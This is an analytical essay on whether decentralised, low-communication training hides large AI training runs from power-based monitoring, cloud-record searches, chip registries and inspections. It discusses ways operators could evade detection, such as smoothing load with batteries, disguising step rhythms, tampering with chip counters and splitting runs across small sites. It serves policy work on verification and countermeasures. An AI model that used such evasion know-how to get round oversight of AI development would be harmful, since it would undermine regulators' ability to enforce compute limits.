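A single server in a large shared building is hard to find by its power use, but so is any other small load. The claim that matters for policy is broader: that low-communication training makes even very large runs unrecognisable. It rests on four premises:

1. Observers recognise a training run by the rhythm of its power use.
2. Low-communication methods remove the rhythm.
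3. They remove it at the place where the observer measures.
4. Nothing else would identify the run.

The claim that losing the rhythm defeats detection fails for any observer for whom one of its premises is false. The premise that these methods remove the rhythm is only partly true for any observer, because the chips within a worker still step together. The workers lose their alignment with each other, for part of each round in DiLoCo and permanently in an asynchronous run. The effect on detection therefore depends on whether a meter covers one chip, one worker or many workers.

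| Observer | Does recognition need the rhythm? | Is the rhythm gone there? | Other evidence at the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the chip | Only in part | No | Memory use, the update that ends each step, departures from declared work |
| At a building with one large worker | Yes, with present methods | No | Energy total |
| At a building with several large workers | Yes, with present methods | Weaker, but not gone | Energy total |
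| On the grid | Yes | Largely, if workers are unaligned or sites smooth their load | Size and location of the load |

### At the chip

A chip in a DiLoCo worker runs the forward pass, the backward pass and the parameter update in every inner step, as it would in any other training run. In the 930 recordings behind *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the update seemed to make training particularly recognisable. This sign of training should therefore remain under DiLoCo.

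Nobody appears to have published a test of any power or telemetry classifier on DiLoCo or an asynchronous method, so whether detection would still work has to be inferred. The nearest evidence is the 224 ordinary multi-chip training runs in Rahman and Tajdari's data, on machines with up to eight data-centre chips. INTELLECT-1's workers were servers of the same size and did much the same work between exchanges, so there is little reason to expect the classifier to fail on them.

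Step length could cause more trouble. The studies that used current probes analyzed five-second windows and counted a window as training only if it contained a complete step. INTELLECT-1's steps took about 23 seconds, so none could have fit. The published detection rates therefore don't cover runs with steps this long, whether or not they use DiLoCo, and an inspector would need to test longer windows.

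The main obstacle to detection at the chip is trusting the readings. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two people who might want to hide training. A cloud customer controls only the software that runs on the rented machines, so the cloud provider can read the chips' counters without relying on the customer's honesty. The owner of a data centre controls everything, so the chips would have to prevent the owner from switching off the counters, altering their values or feeding false ones to the inspector. The protected counters and monitoring software that this requires don't exist yet, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

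An inspector could avoid the problem with a sensor on the chip's supply cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a method that flags any departure from recordings of the declared work. Because the method needs no examples of training, it wouldn't matter much how a developer organises a run, as long as the chip behaves differently from one doing the declared work. In a test on one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

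The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour, so an inspector of a large site would have to combine the results from many chips. The check can also miss all the hidden training, with no sign of a fault, if its recordings are incomplete or contaminated. Testing the monitor on known training work exposes some of these failures but not all.

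### At the building

Published methods for detecting training from a building's power meter need the rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues limit theirs to synchronous training. But training within each DiLoCo worker is synchronous, so their method should still work if one worker fills the building.

When N unaligned workers share a building, their combined swing is smaller by a factor of about √N. This may not be enough to hide the run, because the method scores how far the strongest frequency stands above the others, not how large the swing is. The irregular fluctuations of independent workers partly cancel as well. Suppose that one big synchronous run produces a rhythm of strength S (measured as power in the spectrum) against irregular fluctuations of strength M. If N unaligned workers with the same total load and nearly the same step length replace it, the contrast becomes

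(S/N) / (M/N) = S/M

which is the same as before. Fluctuations from other work in the building don't shrink, but in Kimpson and colleagues' simulated site these are small. Each of the eight background jobs takes 1.25% of the AI load, while each of eight equal workers would take about 11%.

The method might therefore still detect a run whose swing has fallen by almost two-thirds. Detection would be harder if clearly different step lengths split the rhythm into several weaker ones, or whenever the workers' swings nearly cancelled out. A simulation could settle how much this matters, but no one has published one.

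Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who deliberately disguise a synchronous run. They combined the results from a day of five-minute windows, which limited false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run. The most successful disguise escaped detection in 13% of runs, and in a small training experiment it needed 93% more computation to reach the same loss. That figure doesn't apply to low-communication training, which reduces quality much less, so it isn't evidence that losing the rhythm by other means would require much more computation.

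Building-level detection has two weaknesses even without DiLoCo. First, the method's search range excludes slow steps, including the 4.8-second steps of Epoch AI's fully synchronous 10 GW design. An observer could search for slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of the recording. Second, loads other than training can cause false alarms. In measurements of a single A100, the chip's own power management produced a cycle at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. Inference on a large batch of documents can also repeat regularly. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each site's known false rhythms, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves.

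If on-site batteries hide the rhythm from the building meter, an inspector could place a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the storage is inside the racks, the second meter has to be installed there too.

### On the grid

The argument that losing the rhythm defeats detection is strongest for someone monitoring the grid. Power swings from unaligned workers at different sites partly cancel out, utilities' fifteen-minute averages never showed the rhythm of training steps, and operators who smooth their load remove much of what remains. Smoothing would have removed most of this evidence even if every developer had kept training synchronously.

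A grid company can still tell that a large load exists and where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, describes power monitoring as a complement to satellite images. An unusual power draw may reveal a site that looks like an ordinary building, while satellite images may show a site that hides its power draw. But power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, which may be unrealistic in a hostile country.

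Neither source shows what the chips are computing. Satellite images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centres from others, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with enforcement proposals, would therefore use unusually high power consumption as a reason to send inspectors. The inspectors can establish what the site does once they arrive, so the rhythm isn't needed to decide where to send them.

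### The energy floor

Total energy is the feature that low-communication training changes least. A run of C operations uses

E = C · p / (u · F)

where F is the peak speed of a chip, u is the share of that speed the run achieves, and p is the power per chip, including its share of the rest of the site. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the usual 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take 70 million chip-hours. At 1.05 kW per chip, this is 74 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 34 MW for 90 days.

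The 1.05 kW is lower than the 1.4 kW assumed earlier for the same chip because a floor should assume an efficient site. Latif and colleagues measured an eight-chip server drawing 0.99 kW per chip during training, before cooling, and *How to Catch a GPU* gives about 10 MW for a site with 10,000 H100s, or about 1 kW per chip. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Run | Energy | Average power over 90 days |
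|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (EU threshold) | 7.4 GWh | 3.4 MW |
| 10^26 operations (California threshold) | 74 GWh | 34 MW |
| 10^26 operations at 20% utilisation, same power per chip | 147 GWh | 68 MW |
| Eight DiLoCo workers matching the quality of a conventional run of 10^26 | 88 GWh | 41 MW |
| 10^26 operations on GB200 racks, on Epoch AI's figures | 48 GWh | 22 MW |

Two of the rows show that less efficient training raises the total. The 20% utilisation is about what Pluralis reported for its 8B run, but chips draw less power while waiting, so the true increase would be smaller. The 88 GWh includes the energy for 20% more computation to make up for lower quality, in line with the results of Charles and colleagues. A developer doesn't need that extra energy to reach a legal threshold, since the threshold is based on the number of operations, not the quality of the model.

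#### What an energy total can rule out

A site's total energy use limits how much training it can have done. A site that averages 10 MW for 90 days uses 21.6 GWh, enough for about 2.9 × 10^25 operations on H100s or about 4.5 × 10^25 on GB200 racks. Both figures are above the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. An inspector looking for breaches of the California law could rule out this site unless it was part of a larger run.

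A site's total energy use can't show that it trained a model. *How to Catch a GPU* quotes estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which are probably too low because they leave out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Any of these data centres could use tens of gigawatt-hours on inference, scientific computing or ordinary cloud services. If developers split a run across sites, the observer also has to know which sites' totals to add together.

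The limit is looser still when an operator runs legitimate work and may be hiding something else on the same chips. The reason is that the energy per operation varies. In the tests by Kimpson and colleagues on the A100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of the number format. Even within the 16-bit format it varied by a factor of two, depending on the data. They calculated the largest amount of undeclared computation that an energy total can't exclude, as a share β of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format:

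β(h) = min[ s · h + b, (1 − h) · γ ]

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The first expression is the energy limit. It grows with h because the uncertainty about the declared work's energy, s, leaves more room for hidden work, and b adds the uncertainty about idle power. The second expression is the time limit. Hidden work must fit into the time the declared work leaves free, although a faster number format can do γ times as many operations in that time. The measurements give s ≈ 2.1, b ≈ 0.26 and γ = 2. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16.

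So in the worst case, the energy total can't rule out hidden work greater than the chip's nominal capacity. This is a cautious upper bound that assumes everything favours the operator at once. A schedule Kimpson and colleagues constructed for comparison hid at least 0.41. If the inspector can rerun the declared work under known conditions, and the rules restrict the operator in other ways, β falls to 0.059. Energy readings are therefore much more useful when the operator must also declare its work and let someone check the declaration.

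### Does splitting a run put it beyond regulation?

The debate about regulation began before most of the evidence was available. After the California bill SB 1047 was vetoed, Hyperdimensional's essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that developers could split 10^26 operations across many sites and make their runs harder for governments to notice. It particularly criticised proposals to check the identity of data-centre customers only above a compute threshold, since anyone who split a run finely enough would stay below it.

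The essay listed several unknowns, including whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip. Covenant-72B and Google's mixed-chip experiment have since shown that both are possible, though far below the legal thresholds. The essay's criticism applies best to rules that count computation at each facility. The EU and California instead count all the computation that goes into a model, wherever it takes place, so splitting a run doesn't remove the developer's duties under either law. It can, however, make a breach harder to discover.

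Kryś and colleagues call this the erosion of detectability. Their argument is about where chips are and the traffic between them, not power traces. Regulators could once assume that training would take place at a few large, conspicuous sites, but low-communication methods weaken that assumption. They also warn that customer checks and workload monitoring are developing too slowly. However, they expect large companies to keep their lead because training still takes vast numbers of chips, and consider export controls on chips as relevant as before.

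The compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about losing track of training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity to train a leading model, even across several sites. A government could monitor these companies' chip purchases, and firms that rent out computers already collect data on how customers use them. Heim and Pilz also argued that the sites would be too large to hide and that connecting them would require visible construction. Decoupled DiLoCo has since weakened the argument about construction.

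Their point about ownership holds for any training method, because it depends on who can buy enough chips, not on where the chips are or how closely they synchronise. Transformer adds the caveat that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips than pretraining, so it is better suited to scattered machines. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the effect of the shift towards reinforcement learning was highly uncertain.

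### Looking for split runs in cloud records

Most developers without their own data centres rent chips from cloud companies, whose records can be searched for split runs without using power traces. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes doing this in three steps.

The cloud provider first marks a job as possible training if it exceeds a threshold for total operations, operations per second or bandwidth between machines. If the law applies from 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations, so that the search includes parts of a larger run. For each customer, the software then combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If the combined computation or speed is high enough for a regulated run, an inspector investigates.

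The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs, that they verify their customers' identities, and that they share records with each other or with a regulator. Providers already collect most of this information, but sharing it would require new laws or agreements, possibly between countries. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that took much longer would be outdated by the time it was finished.

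Low-communication training reduces the data exchanged between parallel jobs, which one part of this scheme measures. Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be conspicuous for a very large model, and that exchanges at regular intervals form their own pattern. Their evidence on low-communication training covers models only up to a billion parameters, but Covenant-72B makes a larger test possible.

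Seferis and Fist suggest setting the data limit by multiplying the size of the model by the number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. Covenant-72B's parameters take up about 145 gigabytes in 16-bit format, and the run took about 186,000 inner steps, so the product is 27,000 terabytes. Reducing that to a thousandth gives a limit of 27 terabytes. A participant who stayed for the whole run would have uploaded about 12 terabytes and downloaded roughly 200 terabytes of other participants' updates. This traffic would have exceeded the limit if both directions were counted, but not if only uploads were. This supports Seferis and Fist, though with a much smaller margin than they expected. They concede that their method would fail if the parts of a run could train with almost no exchange.

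False alarms are another difficulty. At full speed, 130 H100s could in theory perform 10^24 operations in 90 days, so the first step would mark many customers who only run inference. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider an unnecessary inspection better than a missed training run. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the whole approach depends on each provider being able to classify the jobs on its own chips. Their classifier could help sort the marked jobs, and a cloud provider is in a good position to use it because customers can't alter the counters.

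None of this covers companies that train in their own data centres, as Google and Meta do. They have no cloud provider to report on them, so regulators would have to rely on inspections, chip ownership records and the companies' own disclosures.

### Very small sites and Rahman's countermeasures

The most pessimistic assessment is *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who also co-wrote the telemetry study. Rahman concludes that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed existing compute thresholds by spreading a run over many sites, each too small to fall under any proposed monitoring rule, though the run would be considerably less efficient.

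Such a run is hard to detect by its power use because each site is small. A conventional synchronous job on the same few machines would be just as hard to detect. Low-communication training matters in Rahman's scenario because it lets small sites work on one model, and the loss of rhythm makes the run almost no harder to detect.

#### How far the small experiments can be stretched

One objection is that nobody has trained a model this way near the legal thresholds. Rahman concedes that his calculations extrapolate a long way. He based the efficiency formulas on experiments that used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies of the model, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B used about a hundredth of the computation of some of the runs he considers feasible.

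Rahman replies that his assumptions are mostly pessimistic and that Covenant-72B, which appeared after he first built his model, did better than several of them. It compressed its updates far more than he had assumed, which is good evidence that compression works on larger models. But the largest loss in most of his examples comes from averaging many copies that have drifted apart. Covenant-72B had at most 20 contributors at a time, so we can't tell from it how bad that loss becomes with hundreds.

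Rahman acknowledges that some of his other assumptions favour the developer. He assumes that there is enough good training data, that a secret run could last up to two years, and that every worker finishes on time. He maintains that distributed runs could cross the thresholds even if the details are wrong, but admits substantial uncertainty about the exact figures above 10^26 operations. His conclusion is more credible for the EU's threshold than for California's, which is ten times further from anything researchers have tested.

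#### Measures that don't depend on power

Rahman rates several countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden they would place on everyone else. The ratings are his own judgements, since no government has tried these measures against a hidden training run.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
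| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |

The low rating for internet monitoring doesn't contradict Seferis and Fist, because a cloud provider knows which customer rented which chips and how much data those chips exchanged, while an internet provider carries encrypted traffic for millions of customers and doesn't know what computers they have.

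A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and every transfer. Splitting a run makes it less efficient, so the developer needs more chips, and Rahman argues that this makes a registry especially useful. But developers can mix old and new chips in one run, so chips sold before the registry began would leave a gap in its coverage for years.

Location checks would show whether registered chips are where their owners say. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip sends back an answer that only it could produce. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after t seconds, the chip can be at most

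distance = c · t / 2

from the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply within two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km. If many chips stopped replying, that would itself be a warning. Rahman notes that current chips have no such mechanism and that manufacturers can't add it to many of those already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that owners might be able to falsify the result, because current chips probably aren't secure enough against tampering.

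Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. A run spread over hundreds of sites needs many more people to buy, install and maintain the machines than a run at one site, and any of them could report it. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. The objection is that such rewards will rarely reach people working on a foreign government's secret project, which explains the low rating against states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also regards whistleblower programmes as effective against training split among small clusters, as it does chain-of-custody checks, which track chips from one holder to the next.

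Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control. The United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's sites between 2011 and 2022, according to Rahman. Inspectors first need a reason to visit a particular building, and finding one is difficult when the sites are small. Evidence from one site could, however, lead them to the others. An asynchronous run can continue after losing some of its workers, so Rahman recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across the suspected network instead of going to one site at a time.
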